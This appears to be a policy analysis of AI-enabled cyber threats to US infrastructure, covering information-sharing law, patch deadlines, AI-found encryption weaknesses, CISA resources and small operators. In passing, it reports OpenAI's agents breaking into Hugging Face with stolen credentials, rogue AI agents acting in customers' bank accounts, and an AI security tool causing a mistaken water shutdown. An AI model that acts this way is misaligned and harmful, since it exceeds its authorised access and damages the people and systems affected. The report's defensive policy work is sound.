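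These findings reflect what experts told GAO, and the report does not measure how much information companies withhold. GAO calls its 16 policy options a menu, so no agency has to accept or reject them as it would a formal recommendation. One option is to improve threat information sharing, and others would help with problems that members have raised this year. GAO suggests requiring a person's approval before an AI security tool takes a consequential action, and keeping a manual or rule-based fallback. A city with both would be much less likely to suffer the mistaken water shutdown that Representative Delia Ramirez described in June. GAO also suggests more research on identifying AI agents, which could help banks that cannot tell a customer's agent from a rogue one.

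### Whether the law covers what AI developers know

AI developers can see information that utilities and banks cannot, including what attackers ask the developers' models to do. How well the law covers this information depends on what the developer wants to share.

A developer might want to share a list of 40 accounts that used its model to write malware aimed at hospitals. The malware and the network addresses behind the accounts almost certainly count as indicators. It is less clear which names the developer could share. It could probably share an email address that an attacker set up for the purpose, but some of the accounts may belong to innocent customers whose passwords the attacker stole. The developer would have to remove any personal information it knew belonged to those customers, unless that information was directly related to the threat. Its lawyers might also worry that the list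 looks like a customer list, because the antitrust protection does not cover exchanges of customer lists between competitors. Listing only accounts with evidence of hacking, and sharing technical details before names, would reduce both risks.

The law's coverage also depends on the kind of misuse. If the 40 accounts had asked for help with a biological weapon, the law probably would not cover the list, because the danger would not be to a computer or its data. A developer might therefore have to use a different channel, with different protections, for each kind of misuse it finds.

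A batch of unpatched flaws is a much easier case, since the law's definition of an indicator specifically includes vulnerabilities. The law would protect Anthropic if it shared its backlog of such flaws, whether with software maintainers or through CISA's process. In practice, though, an exchange built to spread warnings quickly is the wrong place for a flaw that nobody can fix yet, because any recipient could leak it. It is better to tell the maintainer privately and give CISA enough detail to warn operators once a patch exists.

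A developer might also fear that an intelligence agency would keep the flaw for its own use. The law lets the government use shared information only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, responding to serious threats and prosecuting certain crimes, and foreign spying in general is not on the list. That gives developers some reassurance, though they would have trouble finding out if an agency broke the rule.

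Evidence of distillation is the most doubtful of the three, because a distiller's requests can look like an ordinary customer's. A company that distilled a model through a paid account under its own name would break the developer's terms but might not threaten the security of any system. The law's exclusion refers only to consumer terms, so it may not cover a business contract, but the developer would still have to explain what the distiller had attacked.

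The developer's case is stronger when the distiller uses fraud, as American labs accuse Chinese companies of doing. Fake accounts and hidden locations are ways of getting around security controls, so a developer could reasonably call them indicators. The same would be true of stolen credentials. A lab could probably share the proxy addresses behind a campaign, but would have a weaker case for sharing an analysis of which questions the distiller asked and what its model learned from the answers.

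Countermeasures raise another problem. A lab that wanted to share its method for giving suspected distillers altered answers, as federal agencies recommend, would have to show that the method was a defensive measure, but the law's definition excludes anything that substantially harms someone else's system or information. A distiller might argue that altered answers had damaged its model. That would be awkward in an American court because the distiller would have to admit to distilling, but a customer wrongly flagged as a distiller could make the same argument without such an admission.

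The law is least useful when the developer is at fault. In July, OpenAI could have treated the stolen credentials and attack methods its agents used against Hugging Face as indicators and shared them quickly with CISA and the victim. The law would have protected the sharing, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in. Infrastructure operators would want early warning that an unreleased model is good at hacking, but test results showing this may not count as an indicator because nobody has attacked anything yet.

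### Antitrust and the Frontier Model Forum

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told the House subcommittee in June that antitrust concerns were limiting what AI companies could do about distillation. The evidence needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies. According to Hendrix's transcript, Meserole said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it.

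That caution makes sense because the Forum's six members compete with each other, and antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors about whom to serve. Suppose three of them agreed to cut off a company that resells access to their models. The public would benefit if the reseller was running a distillation campaign, but the three would have organized a boycott if it was a legitimate startup with lower prices. The 2015 law lets competitors exchange indicators and help each other against a cybersecurity threat, but it does not permit boycotts, and it is unclear how much distillation counts as such a threat.

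The companies can probably do more than they have. They could exchange the network addresses and timing patterns of fraudulent accounts, then each decide separately whether to ban anyone. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Forum could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls, and officials could provide it without a new law.

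Congress could go further and state that large-scale fraudulent access to a model counts as a cybersecurity threat. It should keep the ban on boycotts, because the Forum's members would profit if cheap copies of their models left the market. A broader exemption could let them treat an ordinary competitor as a distiller.

The Forum already runs a channel for its members to share information with each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities that are specific to frontier AI, under an agreement they signed in 2025. Meserole said leading developers also have separate agreements with government agencies. He wanted Congress to build on these and on the ISACs instead of creating something new.

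Both arrangements leave out the people who run infrastructure. A member could warn its five counterparts that criminals were using AI agents against hospital login pages, and a separate report might reach CAISI, but hospitals would hear of the attacks only if somebody told them. The Forum could agree to send any sector-specific warning to that sector's ISAC and to CISA at the same time. Hospitals could act on the attackers' addresses and methods without learning anything sensitive about the model. If Congress lets the 2015 law lapse again, the developers' lawyers would have a reason to delay even these warnings.

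## Security rules for power, water, pipelines, hospitals and banks

A hospital warned about an AI agent still has to keep the agent out of its network. Regulators' power to make operators prepare for such attacks varies by sector. Most security rules apply whatever tools an attacker uses, so regulators don't need a new law to require basic defenses against AI. But the rules apply to operators, not to the developers of AI models, and many were written before models could write exploits.

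| Sector and regulator | Legal basis | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage grid: Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Section 215 of the Federal Power Act | Control access to important systems, patch them and watch for intruders | In force; FERC approved stronger standards in March and August 2026 |
| Pipelines and rail: Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Emergency powers in a 2001 transportation security law | Separate control systems from office networks, patch and monitor them | Temporary directives; permanent rule proposed November 2024 |
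| Water: Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act | Assess risks, including to computers, every five years and write an emergency plan | In force for systems serving over 3,300 people; EPA withdrew a broader 2023 policy |
| Hospitals: Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law | Protect electronic patient records | In force; stricter version proposed January 2025 |
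| Ports: Coast Guard | Maritime Transportation Security Act | Appoint a cybersecurity officer and follow a security plan | Took effect July 2025; plans due July 2027 |
| Banks: federal bank supervisors | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Run a security program and submit to examinations | In force |

### How strong the rules are

Electricity has the most detailed rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write a standard itself. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The law excludes local distribution lines, so state regulators generally oversee the last few miles of wire to a hospital.

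On March 19, 2026, FERC approved new baseline controls for "low-impact" systems, the smaller sites that had faced the lightest requirements. The controls reduce the risk of coordinated attacks on many such sites, according to FERC (2026). That risk has probably grown, since AI agents make it easier to attack a hundred small targets at once. In August, FERC approved an expanded standard on monitoring traffic inside control networks, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026). Monitoring can catch an intruder who got in before a patch was available.

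TSA began issuing its pipeline directives after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. It can issue them without public comment, but they expire unless TSA renews them. Ampyx Cyber reports that energy companies at GAO's panel in July 2026 still listed them among their overlapping obligations. Both the pipeline directive and the Coast Guard rule refer to CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The directive requires pipeline companies to prioritize those flaws but lets them set the timetable. The Coast Guard requires ports and ships to patch them "without delay" in critical systems or document another safeguard.

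Water has the weakest rules. A utility must certify to EPA that it has assessed its risks, but it doesn't have to send the assessment or fix everything it found. EPA reported in May 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating this requirement, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

The hospital rule protects patient records, so it covers the theft of a database better than an attack on a ventilator that holds no patient data. The 2025 proposal from HHS would require hospitals to encrypt data, add a second login step and install critical patches within 15 days. It would also have them include AI tools that handle patient data when they inventory their technology and assess its risks. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, which explains much of the industry's opposition.

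Bank supervisors rely less on fixed requirements. Their examiners visit banks, review how they handle security and can order improvements, so they could already ask about frontier models without a rule change. They can also examine companies that provide certain services to banks. These might include some AI suppliers, although a general-purpose model developer would probably dispute that it is covered. Treasury published a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance in March 2024, two years before Mythos.

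### AI tools inside the grid's control networks

Regulators have also begun to look at AI that operators install themselves. FERC staff released lessons from their 2026 audits on October 13. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), the staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the security standards cover. Operators generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to sensitive systems and information.

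The standard that auditors applied was written for people. It requires an operator to approve each person's access and withdraw it promptly when someone leaves. An AI agent doesn't leave, but a vendor can replace its underlying model overnight. NERC could reasonably require operators to reapprove an agent's access whenever that model changes.

New York has gone further in one respect by ordering 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI, and how they govern it, by November 16, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026). With such a list, a regulator could quickly see which utilities were exposed to a newly discovered flaw in a popular AI product.

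The FERC audits also found that some new generators, a category that includes solar and battery plants, had been selling power before their owners registered with NERC, in one case for over a year. Other companies ran several plants from a single control point, which should have counted as medium-impact, but each plant was self-rated as low-impact. The misclassification matters because NERC's patching rule does not apply to low-impact systems.

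### Thirty-five days, three days and 48 hours

NERC's current patching standard, *CIP-007-6*, requires a utility to check at least every 35 days whether newly released security patches apply to its systems. Within 35 days of finishing that check, the utility must install the applicable patches or write a plan to reduce the risk some other way. Its successor, *CIP-007-7*, which FERC approved in March, keeps both periods and takes effect in 2028. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the date for this group of standards as July 1, which fits the 24-month formula in FERC's order better than the April 1 date in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

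Federal agencies have much shorter deadlines for fixing dangerous flaws. CISA started its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used in 2021. Deadlines of about two weeks were still common in spring 2026. In a May 2026 briefing, the grid operator PJM noted that agencies had two weeks to patch zero-days in Microsoft Defender. In the same list of alerts, PJM warned about a new frontier model that sped up the discovery of flaws (Gluck (2026), in *Security Update*).

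CISA's June directive replaced those deadlines with ones based on risk. The three-day limit applies only to flaws that meet all four criteria, including internet exposure and a listing in the catalog. According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, other flaws must be fixed within two weeks or two months, and the least serious can wait for the next major upgrade.

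For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch. This is a sensible addition, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's suggested schedule starts with identifying affected systems within two hours and ends with a report within 72 hours.

Suppose a federal agency and an electric utility use the same model of remote-access device for staff. At the utility, it protects a medium-impact control center. The utility finished its last patch check on March 1, 2027, and the next day the manufacturer announces a flaw that meets CISA's technical tests for the three-day deadline. Suppose also that CISA lists the flaw on the day attacks begin and that the agency's three days start then.

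| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The manufacturer announces the flaw and releases a patch |
| March 4 | Attackers start using the flaw, and CISA adds it to the catalog |
| March 7 | The agency must have installed the patch and checked for intruders |
| April 5 | The utility must have checked whether the patch applies |
| May 10 | The utility must have installed the patch or written a plan |

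The utility could comply fully with the rule and still have an unpatched device 67 days after the attacks began. It might not install the patch on May 10 either, because it sets the timetable in its own plan and one of its senior managers can approve an extension. A careful utility would act much sooner, but the rule doesn't require it to.

The two-day gap before the attack is realistic. Dragos' *Electric Year in Review Threats and Defensive Priorities* (2026) describes a group that targets power, water, and oil and gas companies. The group exploited flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software within 48 hours of their disclosure, and in some cases handed its access to other hackers for deeper intrusions.

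Other estimates are shorter. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) warned water utilities in April that the time between discovering a flaw and turning it into a weapon had "collapsed into hours." *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), a Siemens Energy article in POWER Magazine, puts the time AI needs to exploit a flaw at 15 minutes. Dragos and Siemens Energy both sell security services to utilities, and these figures describe fast attackers, not the average flaw. They still make a 70-day allowance for an internet-facing device hard to justify.

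Few organizations fix flaws at close to CISA's pace. Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalog in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Tenable. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, Paubox reports.

A three-day deadline is difficult even for agencies. In its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the law firm Wiley calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and points out that it assumes a fix already exists. CISA has kept setting short deadlines anyway. In late October it gave agencies until that Thursday to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was unclear.

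Cloud companies that serve the government had to adopt matching rules by December 7, the same deadline the agencies had, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves these companies. Some utilities and hospitals may benefit without doing anything, because they use the same cloud products. How strictly CISA will treat late agencies is uncertain. SecurityWeek reports that the earlier directive, which the June one replaced, did not penalize agencies for missing deadlines.

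### Why operators resist faster deadlines

Operators have good reasons to be cautious about installing patches quickly. A faulty update to a controller at a water plant can stop water treatment. Many industrial machines run for decades on old software, and installing a patch that the manufacturer hasn't approved may void the warranty or break a safety function. Some machines can be patched only during a planned shutdown, which may come once a year. A hospital can't easily take a scanner out of service while patients are waiting.

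In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals, banks and airlines. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported a growing consensus that patching AI-discovered flaws had contributed to that month's technology outages. If faster patching can disrupt well-staffed technology companies, a small utility with no equipment for testing patches has even more reason to patch carefully.

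Energy Central points out that NERC's rule gives a utility the same 35 days whether a flaw is dangerous or harmless, so staff spend time documenting patches that barely matter. Utilities already struggle with the paperwork. AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software, states that CIP-007 is the most violated NERC standard year after year. Shortening both periods for every patch could add to the paperwork without making the grid much safer.

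Dragos also found that 26% of the security advisories it reviewed had no patch when they were announced. A deadline for installing patches does not help in those cases. Operators can instead reduce the risk by disconnecting the device, limiting who can reach it or watching it closely.

These arguments are strong against a three-day patching rule for turbines and pumps, but much weaker against a fast deadline for the remote-access device in the example, which the utility could probably take offline for an evening. CISA's directive makes a similar distinction. At one large agency that CISA analyzed, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Paubox. An agency can also get more time by taking the system off the internet.

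NERC should do something similar. It could give utilities a few days to patch or isolate an internet-facing system when a flaw in it appears in the catalog, and let them handle low-risk patches at their next scheduled maintenance. This would add urgent work a few times a year but remove routine work every month. Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws, could help utilities decide which flaws to fix first. It is supposed to send defenders "prioritized and actionable" information (S&P Global, 2026).

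### Courts and the push to deregulate

Regulators that want to go further need clear authority from Congress, as EPA learned in 2023. That March, it told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, joined by two water associations, arguing that EPA had imposed a new requirement without following the rulemaking process. An appeals court paused the policy in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

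A second attempt would now be harder. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means, ending a 40-year-old doctrine of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Days later, in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve*, the court made it easier for newly affected companies to challenge old rules.

Some agencies will be affected more than others. FERC's statute and the law behind the Coast Guard's rule both mention cybersecurity, so those two agencies are fairly safe. HHS is in a weaker position. HIPAA requires safeguards against "reasonably anticipated" threats, which now plainly include AI-enabled attacks, but a hospital could argue that the law does not support a 15-day deadline for patches. Agencies can still win such cases, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did in August 2025, when an appeals court upheld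 its rules on reporting data breaches.

Trump's deregulation policy is the other obstacle. A January 2025 order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one they propose, but it exempts rules that concern national or homeland security. TSA and the Coast Guard could probably use that exemption, while HHS and EPA would have more trouble.

In January 2025, after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into major phone companies, the FCC ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. It reversed that ruling ten months later, in November 2025, under new leadership that preferred to rely on the carriers' voluntary commitments. Despite the move toward deregulation, FERC has approved NERC standards this year. Those standards originate in the industry, which may make them easier for an administration opposed to regulation to accept.

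A House bill would create a similar body to draft water security standards for EPA to approve. The bill would give EPA the clear authority it lacked in 2023 and let people who run water plants write the technical details. Small systems would still need money and staff to comply.

### The April 29 hearing and the committees' questions

On April 29, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee examined how the Department of Homeland Security looks after the communications and information technology sectors. The other sectors depend on these two, but the department is the sector risk management agency for both, not their regulator. The committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026) framed the question as whether the department had enough authority, resources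 and organization to defend the two sectors.

Most witnesses thought CISA did not have enough resources. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, gave the most detailed criticism in *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026). By CISA's own assessment, 40% of positions in key areas were vacant. The president's budget proposed cutting another $707 million, and the office that works with industry would lose 65% of its funding.

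Montgomery also listed work that CISA had not finished or published. The latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015. CISA had given GAO a newer one in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find it online. CISA had also promised Congress a study of telecom vulnerabilities but never released it. The administration had disbanded the board investigating Salt Typhoon before it could finish, so neither phone companies nor the subcommittee had a public report on the breach to consult.

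Scott Algeier, who runs the technology industry's information-sharing center, agreed that cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to respond to attacks, according to Nimitz Tech (2026). Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom said that the intelligence companies receive had become better and more frequent, but that small regional carriers needed more of it.

Members' questions about AI mainly concerned protecting data centers. Representative LaMonica McIver asked what standards a new AI data center should meet before construction. Montgomery suggested protection against drones, enough distance from the street, and cybersecurity and supply chain standards based on federal guidance. Drone protection was a practical concern because Iran had attacked two Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March. Montgomery also wanted data centers to become a separate critical infrastructure sector,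 while Algeier noted that the technology sector's existing arrangements already included them.

A new sector would give data centers a dedicated federal contact but no binding security requirements, which commercial facilities also lack. If Congress wants AI data centers to meet minimum standards, it will have to specify who can enforce them.

Committees that oversee the sector regulators could ask more pointed questions. In December 2025, four months before Mythos, Ball (2025) testified to House Energy and Commerce for the grid's information-sharing center. He said that the center's voluntary sharing is separate from NERC's enforcement and that the mandatory standards provide a "universal foundation" for security. The committee could now ask FERC whether standards with two 35-day periods are still adequate, and ask NERC how many utilities patch their internet-facing devices within a week.

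In November, Senators Cantwell and Rounds raised this year's most specific banking concern, which was about rogue AI agents in customers' accounts. The Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees could raise it with bank supervisors, who can examine how banks verify agents and require changes. The committees responsible for drinking water could ask EPA how many small utilities have certified their latest risk assessments, which were due by June 30, 2026, and whether any of them covered attackers using AI.

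## Help for small operators and readiness for a major incident

Small water systems and rural hospitals often lack the staff to meet even weak security rules. The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on the country's readiness for December 10, 2026. As of December 8 it had not taken place. Subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles announced that it would assess resilience against AI threats, encryption risks and major IT failures, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The hearing page, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When*, lists four witnesses:

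- Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos;
- Stacy O'Mara, chief policy officer of Armadin, a cybersecurity company;
- Tatyana Bolton, who runs the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group focused on the computers that control physical equipment;
- Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies.

Lee and Bolton should be able to explain what a power or water plant needs. But nobody on the list works for CISA, an AI developer, a utility or a hospital, so members will have trouble finding out how many federal employees are available to help.

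The concern about IT failures follows the November outages. On November 18, homeland security and intelligence leaders told the full committee that routine maintenance and patching, not cyberattacks, had caused the disruptions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). That explanation is only partly reassuring, because AI keeps finding flaws that need patches. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade aging systems not designed for today's threats.

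When a water plant's control screens fail, its staff must run the pumps by hand, restore the computers from a backup and reach someone who can help, possibly without email. These immediate tasks are the same whether the cause is a hacker or a bad update, and staff can practice them now.

### Two separate encryption concerns

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove where it came from. It protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure a city's electrical grid, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. It also lets a machine check that a software update came from its manufacturer. For a water plant, this check may matter more than secrecy, because a forged update could be dangerous, while yesterday's pump readings are of little use to a spy. A hospital needs the check too, but it also needs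 secrecy because patient records stay sensitive for decades.

Experts have long expected that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's cryptography, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. Within one week, AI companies and officials disclosed two sets of AI discoveries that are easy to confuse.

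| | Published lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | An unreleased Anthropic model | Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Affects | A type of mathematics used in some of the new standards | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet today |
| Made public | Papers released on November 30 | Only the existence of the weaknesses |
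| Danger now | No practical effect on current security systems | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
| NIST's new standards | Unchanged, though Anthropic has less long-term confidence in the mathematics | Unaffected, because they rely on different mathematics |

The government's warnings on December 2 were hard to interpret. The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether officials meant Anthropic's published research.

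Eight technology companies backed a faster transition to new encryption algorithms. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent. An American official told Axios that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). By then cryptocurrencies had plunged and cybersecurity stocks had soared.

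The two assurances differ slightly. Officials ruled out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which doesn't exclude a narrower one, while the companies ruled out any immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't check either claim because the companies are withholding their methods. That secrecy is reasonable while so many systems still use the affected cryptography.

Members of Congress could still ask in a closed session which kinds of equipment are affected and whether CISA has told the operators who depend on it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so members could also ask what stops it from using the weaknesses for spying. Matthew Guariglia raised this concern about zero-days.

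Anthropic and OpenAI seem to take the problem seriously. They had expected to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys on their most important systems, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the migration. The agencies' deadlines may be later partly because a technology company can update its own software much more easily.

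An executive order cannot impose those dates on a private hospital or a city's water department. Small operators also can't rewrite the cryptography in equipment they bought, so they will mostly have to wait for their suppliers. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a hospital has good reason to ask its suppliers about protecting patient records first.

The cheapest step for a small utility is to require post-quantum protection in its next equipment purchase. The NSA warns that buyers who skip this may face "costly hardware replacement." The contract should also require equipment whose cryptography the manufacturer can change through a software update. The lattice results make this second requirement more important, because a controller bought in 2027 may run for 20 years and researchers could find weaknesses in the new mathematics too.

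### CISA's staff and budget

CISA had roughly 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a third of them that year. Mark Montgomery testified that 40% of positions in key areas were vacant by April 2026. By September, the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). They would replace only about a quarter of those who had left, and new employees need time to learn the work and get security clearances.

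The $707 million cut in the president's budget, roughly a quarter of CISA's funding, would make rebuilding harder. Congress can reject the cut, but the stopgap spending bill introduced on December 8 would run only until March 19. CISA can't easily recruit hundreds of specialists without knowing whether it will have money to pay them in the spring.

In September CISA was also still setting up ANCHOR-CI, its new structure for coordinating with industry. Its councils will probably suit large companies and trade associations better than a water district with five employees.

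The June executive order also expects CISA to help small operators get AI security tools. According to Hendrix's transcript, Ogles told the June hearing that a "central oversight question" would be how CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance and fixes for infrastructure operators.

CISA can do some of this. It issued patching deadlines eight days after the order, which suggests that it can still move quickly when a task is well defined and its authority is clear. It could also test security products, negotiate access to models and publish instructions that a small utility could follow.

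CISA can't give small operators much individual help. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If all 250 new employees worked only on water, each would be responsible for about 200 systems, and none would be left for hospitals or banks. CISA will therefore have to rely on states, trade associations and suppliers to reach most small operators.

### The May 21 hearing and the grant program

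State officials say their states need help too. On May 21, the subcommittee heard from the chief information officers of Tennessee and Florida, New York's director of security and intelligence, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. StateScoop (2026) reported that several state officials asked Congress to fund the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and bring back CISA programs the agency had ended. It also quoted New York's Colin Ahern, who complained of having to "manage nation-state risks while our federal partners step back."

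Their complaint was well founded. According to Legis1, Federal News Network had reported in April that CISA's cyber partnerships with state and local governments were at a "standstill." The agency had also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center in September 2025. The center had given many local governments free or cheap security services that they could not easily replace.

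Congress created the grant program in the 2021 infrastructure law, based on a bill by Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat. Thompson (2026) credits the subcommittee with a long bipartisan commitment to helping state and local governments in *State and Local Cybersecurity*. The program provided $1 billion over four years, according to Govly's *State & Local Cybersecurity* (2026).

The country has about 90,000 local governments, so $250 million a year, divided equally, comes to less than $2,800 each, which would not pay an employee for a month. The money buys much more when a state uses it to purchase one service for hundreds of towns. Tennessee's central technology organization already supports 21 state agencies, according to its chief information officer, Darby (2026). A similar arrangement could give small utilities monitoring and advice that none could afford alone.

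Reports about the program's status seem to conflict because Congress can extend a program without funding it. Congress reauthorized the grants earlier in 2026 but had provided no new money by late May, according to MeriTalk. Govly says the program expires in September 2026. Some states may still be spending earlier awards, but they can't plan a multiyear service around new money that may not arrive.

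The House passed Ogles's PILLAR Act in November 2025. The bill would renew the program for several years and pay a larger share of costs for governments that add a second login step. This is a good use of federal money because a stolen password alone would no longer be enough to get in. The bill had not become law when Jack Cable urged Congress to pass it in June, and it will lapse in early January if Congress does not act.

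Even if PILLAR passes, it would authorize the grants without guaranteeing the money. The subcommittee had already held a hearing on the program in April 2025, according to Congress Docket, so it has examined the problem twice in 14 months. Its members can show that states need the grants, but the appropriations committees decide whether to fund them. A full-year spending bill would be the best place to settle the funding.

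### What Ogles and Fong asked in June

Ogles asked how advanced AI tools would help organizations that struggle to install patches, control who can log in or even list their equipment. He worried that such tools would create "more alerts, more confusion, or more unmanaged responsibility." Sandra Joyce of Google suggested grants that pay for expertise as well as products. Cable said much of security was "low hanging fruit" and did not require frontier models. For example, foreign hackers keep breaking in through poorly protected devices at the edge of a network.

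Representative Vince Fong had discussed the same problem with schools, hospitals, energy providers and water districts in his California district. He pointed out that a specialist company might quickly turn thousands of AI-generated findings into patches, while a rural hospital could receive the same list and have no realistic way to keep up. Cable's main answer was to make the products more secure. That would help the hospital in the long run, but it leaves open how the hospital should handle the findings it has now.

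Fong also noted that military bases in remote areas often depend on local water and power. Joyce said that hackers from China had already embedded themselves in American infrastructure, and the government had confirmed they were not there merely for reconnaissance. A small utility can therefore be important to national security even if it serves few people.

AI may also make ordinary criminals more interested in small targets, because even a small ransom can be profitable if an attack costs almost nothing to attempt. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told members that organizations once not worth an attacker's time may be worth it now. Joyce said criminals were advertising AI chatbots without safeguards for as little as $99 a month, though some offers were fake.

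In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated attacks. Several of them sell security tools and benefit when customers feel urgency, but they can also see how quickly their models are improving. The Hugging Face breach had also just shown what AI agents could do.

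### Frontier tools or basic security first

Suppose a water district serves 4,000 people with five employees and a computer contractor who visits twice a month. Its control screen still has the factory password, and staff connect from home through an old remote-access device. CISA helps the district get a frontier model, which produces a list of 300 possible flaws. Most are in products that only the manufacturers can fix, and the contractor can't tell which of the others are urgent. Changing the factory password would take an afternoon and probably prevent more harm than working through the list.

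| Weakness | Basic remedy | What a frontier model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what is on the network | List every device and check it in person | Sort scan results and point out gaps |
| Factory or shared passwords | Set new ones and add a second login step | Very little |
| Old remote-access device | Replace it or take it offline | Help the manufacturer find and fix its flaws |
| Nobody watches the network at night | Join a shared monitoring service | Review alerts from many districts at once |
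| Ransomware could lock the billing system | Keep a tested backup offline | Help investigate after an attack |
| Outdated cryptography | Ask suppliers for upgrades or replace equipment | Search manuals for affected products |

The list of devices should come first because the district needs it for almost everything else. The district can use it to identify equipment that has a newly announced flaw, is exposed to the internet or uses cryptography that will eventually need replacing. A small operator can start the list with a spreadsheet and a walk around the plant.

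A serious argument against making small operators finish the basics before they get advanced tools is that many have neglected the basics for years because they have nobody to do them, and attackers won't wait. An AI agent that checks settings and drafts instructions might be the closest thing to a security employee that a small district can afford. If only large companies get the best tools, criminals will have even more reason to attack everyone else.

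But a model that can find and exploit flaws is also dangerous to give to an organization with weak passwords. An intruder could take over the account and use the model against the district or its neighbors. The district would probably not meet Anthropic's security requirements for Mythos partners, and it has nobody who would qualify for the company's newer tiers of access.

Small operators should therefore get most of the benefit indirectly. A state security team or a monitoring company could qualify for access once, use the model on behalf of hundreds of districts and send each one a few clear instructions instead of 300 findings. Manufacturers could use the same models to fix their products for every customer. Districts would still have to install many of those fixes, so the grants should pay for technicians as well as software.

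CISA and the states could start with free or cheap scans for equipment exposed to the internet, then help operators disconnect or protect it. When Ogles next questions CISA about the June order, he should ask how many small operators have closed a dangerous connection, because the number with access to a frontier model is a poor measure of whether they are safer.
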